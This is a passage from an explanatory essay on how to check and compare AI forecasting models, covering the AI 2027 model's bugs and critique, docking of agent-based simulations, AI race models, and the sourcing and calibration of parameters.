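| Shrinks by 10% each time | 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Constant | 15 minutes | 45 | 73 | never |
| Constant | 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 234 | never |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the result by more than 13 years if every doubling takes the same time, but by about 15 months at most if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

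The program matches its description, so this isn't an error. The AI Futures Project replied that the test should have changed two inputs, not one. In its view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a far shorter horizon would also have a far longer doubling time. By that rule, if the horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years. The reply is mathematically sound, but the program treats the two inputs as independent, so anyone who updates the starting horizon when a new AI comes out must also remember to adjust the doubling time.

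The date at which the horizon becomes infinite does look like an artefact, though. The important assumption is that doubling gets easier as tasks get longer. The constant 10% cut in doubling time is just a convenient way to code it, and the team has conceded that its choice of function was fairly arbitrary. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30. The original program gave this percentage no range of uncertainty, but Lifland added one in an update in May 2025. Titotal fitted a different accelerating curve to the same measurements about equally well, and it gives a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

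### A fit and a graph from outside the simulation

The second method, which the team preferred, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far and projected that AI would match the best humans on these tasks sometime in 2026. They had to assume where the curve would level off, and chose a score of about 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human level. They wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values above 1.5. Titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the best human level.

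The simulation did not use the curve. In the code, titotal found no function connected to the RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. The curve's 80% range was early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's was September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

The write-up's stated reason for departing from the curve was that METR had reported no new record scores in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve probably overestimated the rate of progress. That is a reason to choose later dates, but Jurkovic's range is earlier than the curve's at both ends.

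At first, titotal accused the AI Futures Project of leaving the hand-entered dates out of the write-up, but withdrew this when the group pointed to the table that contained them. titotal still objected that readers would assume the simulation used the fitted curve. The AI Futures Project answered that its forecasters had published different dates, which could not all have come from one curve. It also defended using judgment to adjust a fit that there is reason to distrust. But it agreed that the text was unclear, reworded it, and dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

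A graph on the AI 2027 website had even less to do with the program. It showed the measured time horizons and a curve rising from them to a superhuman coder in early 2027. The caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation uses 10%. The curve did not match even the 15% figure. The horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds and a year to go from 16 to 30, so the doubling time fell by about a third. The code that titotal examined contained nothing that could have drawn the curve, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it.

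By then, two of the scenario's authors had publicly compared new AI systems with this curve. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote much of the final text, called the curve AI 2027's prediction. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that a new result was consistent with the prediction but warned that it was far too early to tell.

The AI Futures Project accepted that it should have plotted a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. Months later it found a bug in the plotting code, which had applied the 15% saving to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. It argued that the mix-up had made its case look weaker than it was, because the published curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so an AI that kept up with the curve was ahead of the model. If that is right, though, the new results matched the model's forecast less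 closely than the graph suggested.

### Running the model backwards

The graph had no effect on the forecast, but titotal ran the model backwards and exposed a fault that did. The program multiplies the speed of research by a factor that represents help from AI, where 1 is supposed to mean no help. This factor starts at about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's central estimate, reaches 8.5 with a superhuman coder. In between, the code increased it by equal proportions, so the factor was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, halfway through.

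The factor shrinks by equal proportions going back in time, so it eventually falls below 1. After averaging it with a fixed factor of 1 for computing power, as the program does, titotal found a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022. Taken literally, this means that AI tools were slowing progress by 40% that year. It also conflicts with what the forecasters believed. Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster than it would otherwise have been. According to titotal, the program implied that overall progress had sped up by 66% since 2022, though an increase from 0.6 to 1.1, the rounded figures, would be 83%.

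In its first reply, in June 2025, the AI Futures Project said it had not looked closely at this part of the critique and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. It later found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. Lifland and Jurkovic explain in a correction added in December 2025 that the program should have increased only the part of the factor above 1 by equal proportions, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then added the 1 back. Halfway through, this gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Going backwards, the factor approaches 1 and never falls below it. The mistake had made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

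The critic took this line of code for a bad assumption, but the team called it a slip. Nobody outside the team could have determined which it was, because the write-up did not specify how the factor was supposed to grow. The best evidence of Lifland's intention is that the program stored each factor with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if the calculation did not need it.

The correction also made the model's accelerating curve fit earlier time horizons better and its constant curve fit the earliest of them worse. The team attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing. If they had, they would probably have found the bug.

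### Which objections the team accepted

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had pointed out other problems earlier. Correcting the errors they found, and a few the team had noticed itself, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team described such revisions as normal in a young field, and 30% is still a substantial chance, but a 27-month shift is large for a forecast meant to show that 2027 was a plausible date.

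The team also removed one of its arguments for accelerating growth, which was that companies had been releasing their systems sooner after training them. As titotal showed, shorter delays make progress look faster than it really is.

But the team rejected the broader objection that accelerating growth had too little support. It argued that an AI better than humans at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which growth at a constant doubling time would never reach. It also argued that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these improves at all long tasks together. The opposing view was that METR measures the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it does better than a human, so even a very capable AI could have a finite horizon. The team had acknowledged this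 possibility in its original write-up. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Lifland gives accelerating growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45%.

Another dispute was about complexity. METR had only 11 measurements at the time, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the full version of the simpler method. The team replied that a forecaster who leaves out a factor that matters still has to allow for it later, using intuition that nobody else can inspect.

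The two sides disagreed most about whether the team should have published the model at all. People have to make choices that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school. The AI Futures Project argued that a flawed model combined with judgment is a better guide to these choices than judgment alone. It compared the work to war games, which are useful even though no real war follows the script, and added that publishing lets other people find the mistakes. The critique objected to presenting rough models as rigorous research when people were basing life decisions on them, not to rough models as such.

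The team was right about openness, at least in this case. An outsider found the effects of a bug that the team had missed, and could do so only because the code was public. But almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, long before anyone identified the bug. The forecast carried no general warning that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December 2025, eight months after publication.

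### Correct code and the real world

A program can pass all these checks and still describe nothing real. Galán and colleagues note that a correct model may be invalid for its purpose, and that an incorrect one may occasionally be valid. Even with the bug fixed, if the AI 2027 model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the time horizon grows to infinity within 45 months, because its authors designed it that way. Checking the code cannot show whether real time horizons behave like this.

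Checking the program also cannot show how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same measurements and gave answers that differed by a factor of 80. In the AXRP interview, Lifland calls the shape of the curve and the required level of capability the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. The model that replaced this one in December 2025 still depends on judgments about both.

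## Rebuilding the model and comparing it with others

Someone who checks a program by reading it can easily adopt the programmer's choices without noticing. A tougher check is to write the program again from the published description, without copying the original, and see whether it produces the same results. A reviewer can also compare, or "dock", the model with one that somebody else built for the same subject. If the results differ, the reviewer swaps one part at a time until they find the cause.

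### Docking

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, called this comparison "docking", after the way spacecraft of different designs link up in orbit. They tested whether Sugarscape, a large simulation of an artificial society, could reproduce Axelrod's small model of how culture spreads.

Axelrod's model is a grid of villages. Each village has five cultural features, such as dress or language, and each feature has fifteen possible values. At every step the program picks a village and one of its neighbours, and the more features they already share, the more likely the village is to copy one of the neighbour's differing features. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod then counted the separate cultural regions and found that their number first rises and then falls as the territory gets larger.

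Sugarscape's inhabitants move, eat, trade, fight and have children. Its builders, Epstein and Axtell, turned off these behaviours, fixed one inhabitant to each square and added Axelrod's copying rule. The results did not differ significantly from those of Axelrod's model in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the other, on a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

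The cause was the order in which villages acted. Axelrod's program drew a village at random every time, so one village could act several times before another had a turn. Sugarscape went through the whole list in random order before starting again. The team had noticed this difference and judged it too small to matter. Once they removed it, all the comparisons matched.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of agreement:

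- Numerical identity means that the models give the same numbers, which nobody expects when chance plays a part.
- Distributional equivalence means that repeated runs of the two models give results that statistics cannot tell apart.
- Relational equivalence means that the models show the same relationships, for example that the number of regions falls once the territory passes a certain size.

Sugarscape failed the test for distributional equivalence on the large grid but passed the one for relational equivalence because, like the model it was compared with, it had fewer regions there than on a 10-by-10 grid. The level of equivalence needed depends on the claim. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of some event by 2032 needs distributional equivalence, but relational equivalence is enough for a claim that more competitors mean less safety.

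The distributional test is usually done by looking for evidence that two sets of results differ, and a handful of runs rarely provides enough. A modeller who wants a match can therefore get one by running the programs fewer times. Axtell and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it, so it is best to set the number of runs in advance.

Docking these two models took about 60 hours of work. Axelrod's model is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs, but the team still needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities. Two months later, Axtell realised that Sugarscape was changing the wrong village in each pair. Aligning the models also allowed the team to run a new experiment. When they let the inhabitants move again, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1, so the lasting diversity in Axelrod's model depended on villages staying in place.

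### A rebuild that reversed the result

In 1986 Axelrod published an influential model of how social norms survive. It has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. When an agent defects, it gains 3 and every other agent loses 1. Each time an agent can defect, it knows the chance of being seen, which is drawn at random, and it defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. Any agent that sees a defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none.

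Because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, agents gradually stop doing it and cooperation collapses. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punish those who see a defection and do not punish it. Cooperation held in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times, each for a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found. Over the full million generations, it usually collapsed, and the starting conditions did not affect the final outcome.

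The norm fails because agents gain little from enforcing it when nearly everyone follows it. Very timid agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it is then also unlikely to be caught, so punishing the defector lowers its score and does little to protect it from being punished itself. For long stretches nobody defects, all agents score the same, and vengefulness drifts up or down by chance. If vengefulness is too low when defections resume, bold agents do well and the norm collapses.

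Smaller changes made the norm collapse much sooner. Galán and Izquierdo cut the penalties for failing to punish to a tenth, which they considered more realistic, and the norm quickly disappeared. It also collapsed faster when the mutation rate was cut to a tenth. Three other ways of letting successful agents multiply, all consistent with Axelrod's general idea, gave substantially different results from his. Oddly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because defections became common enough to expose the agents who ignored them.

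Axelrod could not have found this in 1986, because the computing power was not available. The rebuild also contains guesses, because Axelrod's paper did not specify exactly how the population stays at 20, or which agents multiply when all of them earn the same. Galán and Izquierdo warn that the treatment of ties can change the long-run results significantly, and ties are most common when the norm is secure. Their reversal is good evidence that Axelrod's conclusion was fragile, but weaker evidence that norms collapse in the long run under every reasonable version of the model.

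It is also debatable whether a model should be judged by its long-run results. A generation has no fixed length in years, so nobody can say whether 100 generations is a short time for a real society. Galán and Izquierdo argue that a claim about preventing collapse, rather than delaying it, has to hold in the long run. Han and colleagues have the opposite problem with their race model, because they report only long-run shares. A real race between a few AI companies might end long before imitation had produced those shares, so anyone rebuilding the model should also report the early rounds.

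### Two forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model links effective compute to time horizons to estimate how much an Automated Coder would need.

The model then runs through three stages. First, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. Second, the AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. Third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from better taste. With the median settings, better taste alone is not enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling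 of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

METR's simpler model is the work of Thomas Kwa, who put it together in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026. It drops both time horizons and research taste, and consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of the software, C is computing power and L is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and H is the effective compute at which that share reaches half. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and those tasks limit how fast research goes. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and to computing power, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find,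 and v measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Link from effective compute to automation | Through time horizons | Direct |
| Full automation | Possible | The share approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Research taste | A separate skill that can drive an explosion | Not separate from other research work |
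| Unlimited computing power with a fixed staff | Progress stays limited | Progress becomes unlimited |
| Milestone | Automated Coder | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks |
| Median date | Late 2030 with Lifland's settings, 2029 with Kokotajlo's | Mid to late 2032 |

Kwa concludes that the larger model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications", and the simpler model gives this some support. It still reaches 99% automation in the early 2030s despite three assumptions chosen to slow progress: AI never does all the research, time horizons do not accelerate, and doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. So a date in that period does not depend on superhuman research taste or accelerating time horizons, provided that computing power keeps growing as assumed.

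But the two dates are for different events. An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, while Kwa's milestone is the automation of 99% of all AI research. The apparent agreement between the two models also depends on the choice of 99%, because the date changes a lot with the percentage. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that growth rate held, the equation for f would give 95% automation in late 2029, 99% in autumn 2031 and 99.9% in early 2034. Kwa's own median for 99% is later, partly because the full model slows the growth of computing power after 2029.

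At 99% automation, a company with the same staff and computing power would progress only about 2.6 times as fast as it would with no AI help, not a hundred times as fast. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, and 100^0.21 is about 2.6.

The inputs are not independent either. Kwa describes them as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The forecast of computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's. Kwa also based the design on the larger model and discussed it with Lifland. If the shared guesses are wrong, both dates will probably be wrong in the same direction.

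A partial docking of two models suggests that some of their agreement comes from differences that cancel out. Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Model with Kwa's assumption that growth in time horizons doesn't accelerate, and the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. That is later than Kwa's date for what looks like a harder milestone. Using the faster growth in time horizons seen since 2024 brought the date back to 2030.

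On the speed of takeoff, the two models differ by construction. When f is close to 1, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so with fixed staff and computing power Kwa's first equation becomes

dS/dt = constant × S^(1 + αv − β).

This is the takeoff equation from the earlier section with e = αv − β, and it explodes only if e is above zero. Within Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v at most 0.67 and β at least 0.3, so e is at most about −0.07 and no run can explode. Kwa says the model is meant for forecasting dates, not takeoff, and it is not evidence on whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

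Besides matching the inputs and the milestone, a modeller doing a full docking would have to switch off research taste and accelerating horizons in the larger model, compare the whole distributions, and then restore those features one by one. Kwa lists the differences between the models but reports no such test.

A more distant comparison is *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines AI development with economic growth. Kwa's model takes future computing power as given, whereas GATE calculates how much the economy invests, includes the costs of adjusting that investment, and lets the output of automated work pay for further development. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE estimates the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) by comparison with the human brain, and its median settings give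 2034.

That is a different route to a similar date, which makes it better evidence than a simplified copy of the same model. But the milestone is different again, and GATE also relies on effective compute and on a growth equation in which ideas get harder to find. The Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast by Davidson that uses the same brain comparison, originally gave 2040. With newer figures for computing power and software progress, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the choice of inputs can matter as much as the design.

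### Does knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not care who wins.

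Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, and a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can also endanger everyone if they learn that they are evenly matched. Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger when enmity is high but reduces it in the lower row. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, though they write in their abstract, without qualification, that more information means more danger.

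Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's. They call m "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears, and they prove that with public capabilities the states' choices and payoffs become those of the older model. This is docking by algebra, and it shows that the newer model contains the older one as a special case.

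Luck matters most when two rivals know they are level. Their payoffs imply that each then chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the safety level is 0.74 when m is 3 and 0.37 when m is 6. It falls towards zero as m rises and luck disappears, because the smallest cut in safety would then decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state responds less to changes in m when it cannot see its rival's capability. In their main example, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

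That crossing point needs checking with a rebuilt model before anyone relies on it. With the example's μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the older formulas give a risk of 49.5% in both cases. The extra danger from openness above 6 should therefore vanish again as m becomes very large. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for when openness is more dangerous in a race without luck. At this level of enmity, their condition requires a μ above 2.84, while the older formulas require only 1.44, although the models are supposed to match when there is no luck.

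Whatever the exact number, the warning against openness may not hold in a race where luck matters, because it came from a model in which the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. Until someone estimates it for AI, we can't use either model to tell whether making companies or governments reveal their progress would reduce the danger.

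### When models share assumptions

In both race models, states or teams are still safest when they don't know even their own capability, and enmity raises the risk. These are not two independent findings, because both models assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit and, in their basic form, that only the winner's safety matters. If safety work sometimes helped a developer move faster, for instance by making its systems more reliable, both models could be wrong.

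Emery-Xu and colleagues tested the assumption about the winner. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows any state's capabilities, including its own, each state chooses only 55% as much safety as under the original assumption, unless its safety was held at the maximum. Nobody could have found this by rebuilding the older model correctly.

When matched models agree, a programming error is less likely, and the agreement can show that a result doesn't depend on a feature that only one model has. But agreement can't support an assumption that all the models share. Axtell and colleagues made the same point when they began docking models (matching them to compare their results), and said that docking would not replace comparing models with the real world.

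Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models have less in common. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, without using time horizons or effective compute. If revenue starts at about $20 billion a year and multiplies by 4.1 annually, it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the dates above. The group gives this some weight but admits there is "something silly" about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

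## Tracing each number to its source

Models can agree because they share a wrong number, so the reviewer's next job is to find out where each number came from. This means listing every parameter, including any that appear only in the code, and giving each one of five labels:

- A measured value comes from counting or timing the thing itself. METR, for example, timed skilled people on many of the tasks it uses for time horizons.
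- A value estimated from a comparable field comes from data on something similar, such as AI research in the years before AI did much of it.
- An elicited value is the judgment of experts, like the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues took from surveys.
- A borrowed value comes from another model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needs a figure for how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of it on another, and uses the 0.61 in GATE. Models of this kind base that figure on how far capital replaces labour in the whole economy.
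- A convenient value is a round number or a simplification. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds the computing power for experiments constant, for instance.

The reviewer traces each borrowed value back to a source of one of the other four kinds. That source may be a guess, or a measurement of something slightly different from the quantity in the equation. Two values used together may also cover different periods. Tadepalli, for example, divides the growth of AI efficiency between April 2024 and November 2025 by the growth of research staff since late 2022, and acknowledges the mismatch.

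Tracing takes time, so it makes sense to start with the numbers that most affect a model's results. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%.

### Three approaches to calibration

Modellers also have to decide how to combine what they know about the inputs with what they know about the outcomes. Windrum and colleagues compare three common approaches.

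In indirect calibration, the modeller picks some stylized facts about outcomes, builds the model, and keeps only the parameter values that make the model reproduce them. The modeller doesn't have to observe the parameters directly, but very different sets of values may reproduce the same facts.

In the Werker-Brenner approach, the modeller starts from the inputs, giving each parameter the range that existing data allow, or a wide range where there are no data. The modeller then runs the model across all the ranges and keeps the combinations of values whose output best matches the record.

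A history-friendly model represents a single industry, such as computers. The modeller takes the rules and parameters from histories and anecdotes as well as statistics, then checks whether the simulated industry develops as the real one did. But people disagree about history. Windrum and colleagues cite a long dispute among economists over whether an inferior product can become the technical standard.

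Takeoff models come closest to the Werker-Brenner approach, but they may carry out only half of it. Tadepalli sets ranges for six inputs from published evidence and draws 200,000 combinations of values from them. All the data are used to set the inputs, so none are left to show which combinations deserve more weight.

### Fitting a number that nobody can observe

The simplest method in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) is to read a parameter straight from data, such as the ages of homeowners in a model of the housing market. This does not work for a parameter like the strength of selection in the race models, because nobody can observe how strongly a company responds to a rival's success, only whether it copies the rival.

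To fit such a number by the method of simulated moments, the modeller runs the model at many parameter values and picks the one whose summary statistics, or "moments", such as an average, come closest to those of the real data. Bayesian estimation gives each value a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the chance that the model would produce the observed data at that value. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a new probability for each value.

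Suppose researchers found 20 cases in which a company earned 10 less than its rival, and the company copied the rival in 14 of them (70%). The table compares three possible strengths of selection, using the copying formula from the race models and giving each strength the same prior probability. The last column shows the results for only 10 cases and 7 copies.

| Strength of selection | Chance of copying in the model | Squared distance from 70% | Probability after 20 cases | Probability after 10 cases |
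|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.040 | 15.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.001 | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.033 | 7.9% | 18.1% |

Simulated moments would give 0.1 with either 10 or 20 cases, since the share of copies is the same. The Bayesian method also makes 0.1 the most probable strength, but with much more doubt after 10 cases than after 20. Its result depends on the priors too. If the modeller had started with a probability of 80% for a strength of 0.2 and 10% for each of the others, the 20 cases would leave 0.1 at 49% and 0.2 at 41%.

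Platt tested both kinds of method on several models and found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than methods that minimise a distance. The method of simulated moments relies on an arbitrary choice of statistics, which may miss something important. Bayesian estimation needs the probability of the data at each parameter value, which is easy to calculate here but very hard for a large simulation. Platt concludes that neither approach can yet calibrate large models definitively.

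### Where 1.40 and 1.01 come from

Chan and colleagues got their λ of 1.40 (returns to research labour) and β of 1.01 (how quickly ideas get harder to find) by averaging estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill, which Epoch AI published.

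Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year. (Chan and colleagues instead describe the measure as the number of unique authors.) Ho and Whitfill had no yearly figures for the results of that effort, only one average rate of software progress per field. A single rate cannot determine two exponents, so they used Bayesian estimation, with priors that made ordinary exponential growth the typical outcome.

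They warn that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately. They call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is still reasonably accurate. The blow-up date depends on more than r, however. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.386, β is about 0.72, and with the same starting growth rate the blow-up comes after 23 months instead of 16.7. Tadepalli's version of the equation rules out a λ above 1.

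The ratio is uncertain too. The next table gives estimates of r from different data. The ranges for the three paper counts are 90% intervals, and those for chess and inference efficiency are 95% intervals.

| Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, paper counts | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models, paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
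| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI, from Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has much better data on results because chess programs' ratings provide a series of measurements. But chess programming is a small field, and we may learn little about today's AI from its returns.

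The OpenAI figure follows from growth rates that Ho and Whitfill collected for 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year (it tripled), research computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. To combine the two inputs, they weighted computing power by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, a share of 59%. A more careful calculation gave 75%, and they used the average, 67%. The ratio of output growth to input growth is then

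r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This avoids counting papers but leaves out everyone outside OpenAI. If research effort elsewhere grew more slowly, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would raise r. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, because computing power grew quickly throughout these years and some software improvements work well only at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, r would be lower.

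The same spending share causes a bigger problem for the takeoff equation. In an explosion driven by software alone, the AI workforce grows but the computing power for experiments does not. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, as the spending share suggests, r falls to a third of its value. It drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.386 to 0.46 on average, so on the central estimates there would be no explosion.

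That result assumes a particular formula for combining labour and computing power, in which extra labour always helps but only partly makes up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, they found that the two are substitutes. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, they found that the two are strong complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold research back however many AI researchers there were. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

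Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, shows how much can depend on a single input. It is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, divided by the growth rate of research labour, 0.86. The 0.92 pools four estimates: 1.17 from the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, 0.99 from the falling cost of training language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from counting only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Used alone, these would put r at 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The 0.86 is close to the growth in OpenAI's staff that Ho and Whitfill used, so their estimate of r and Tadepalli's are not fully independent.

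### What a doubling time of 4.5 months means

The takeoff equation also needs a starting speed. Chan and colleagues take it from an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Under two readings of that figure, the blow-up comes at 16.7 and 19.0 months. Li and colleagues calculate a third, which appears in the first row of the table.

| What 4.5 months refers to | Starting growth rate | Time the first doubling takes | Blow-up |
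|---|---|---|---|
| The time to double if A kept gaining the same amount each month | 22.2% a month | 2.7 months | 11.5 months |
| The time to double if A kept growing at the same percentage rate | 15.4% a month | 3.9 months | 16.7 months |
| The time the first doubling takes, with acceleration included | 13.5% a month | 4.5 months | 19.0 months |

The middle row is probably closest to what the published figure means, because researchers usually get a doubling time by fitting steady exponential growth to past data. Chan and colleagues use the last row.

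Disagreement about the past rate of progress matters more than the choice of definition. Ho and Whitfill used a tripling each year for OpenAI, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate, with the middle definition and λ and β unchanged, the blow-up comes after 28 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for the whole development process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, the blow-up comes after 13 months.

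Using any past rate as the starting speed is also an assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would multiply the speed of progress by about 16,000, and software would double in 12 minutes, which nobody proposes. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, although experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in order. The forecast of 17 months avoids this problem by assuming, for convenience, that the automated workforce starts at the current pace of progress.

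### What the laboratories have published

AI companies have the data that could replace many of these estimates, and in 2026 they began to publish some. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It later reported that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

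These figures are good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, but none of them is an estimate of λ, β or r. As Li and colleagues explain, an agent's running time is not the same as effective research labour. An agent that works for three days on something a person could do in an hour adds three days to the count. OpenAI's report mentions that growing computing power makes the figures harder to interpret and that people still have to steer the work. The 100-fold rise also does not show how much is spent, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI.

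Anthropic got its 26% figure by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI has automated it. The company published the totals but not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining work is minor chores or the difficult decisions that delay everything else.

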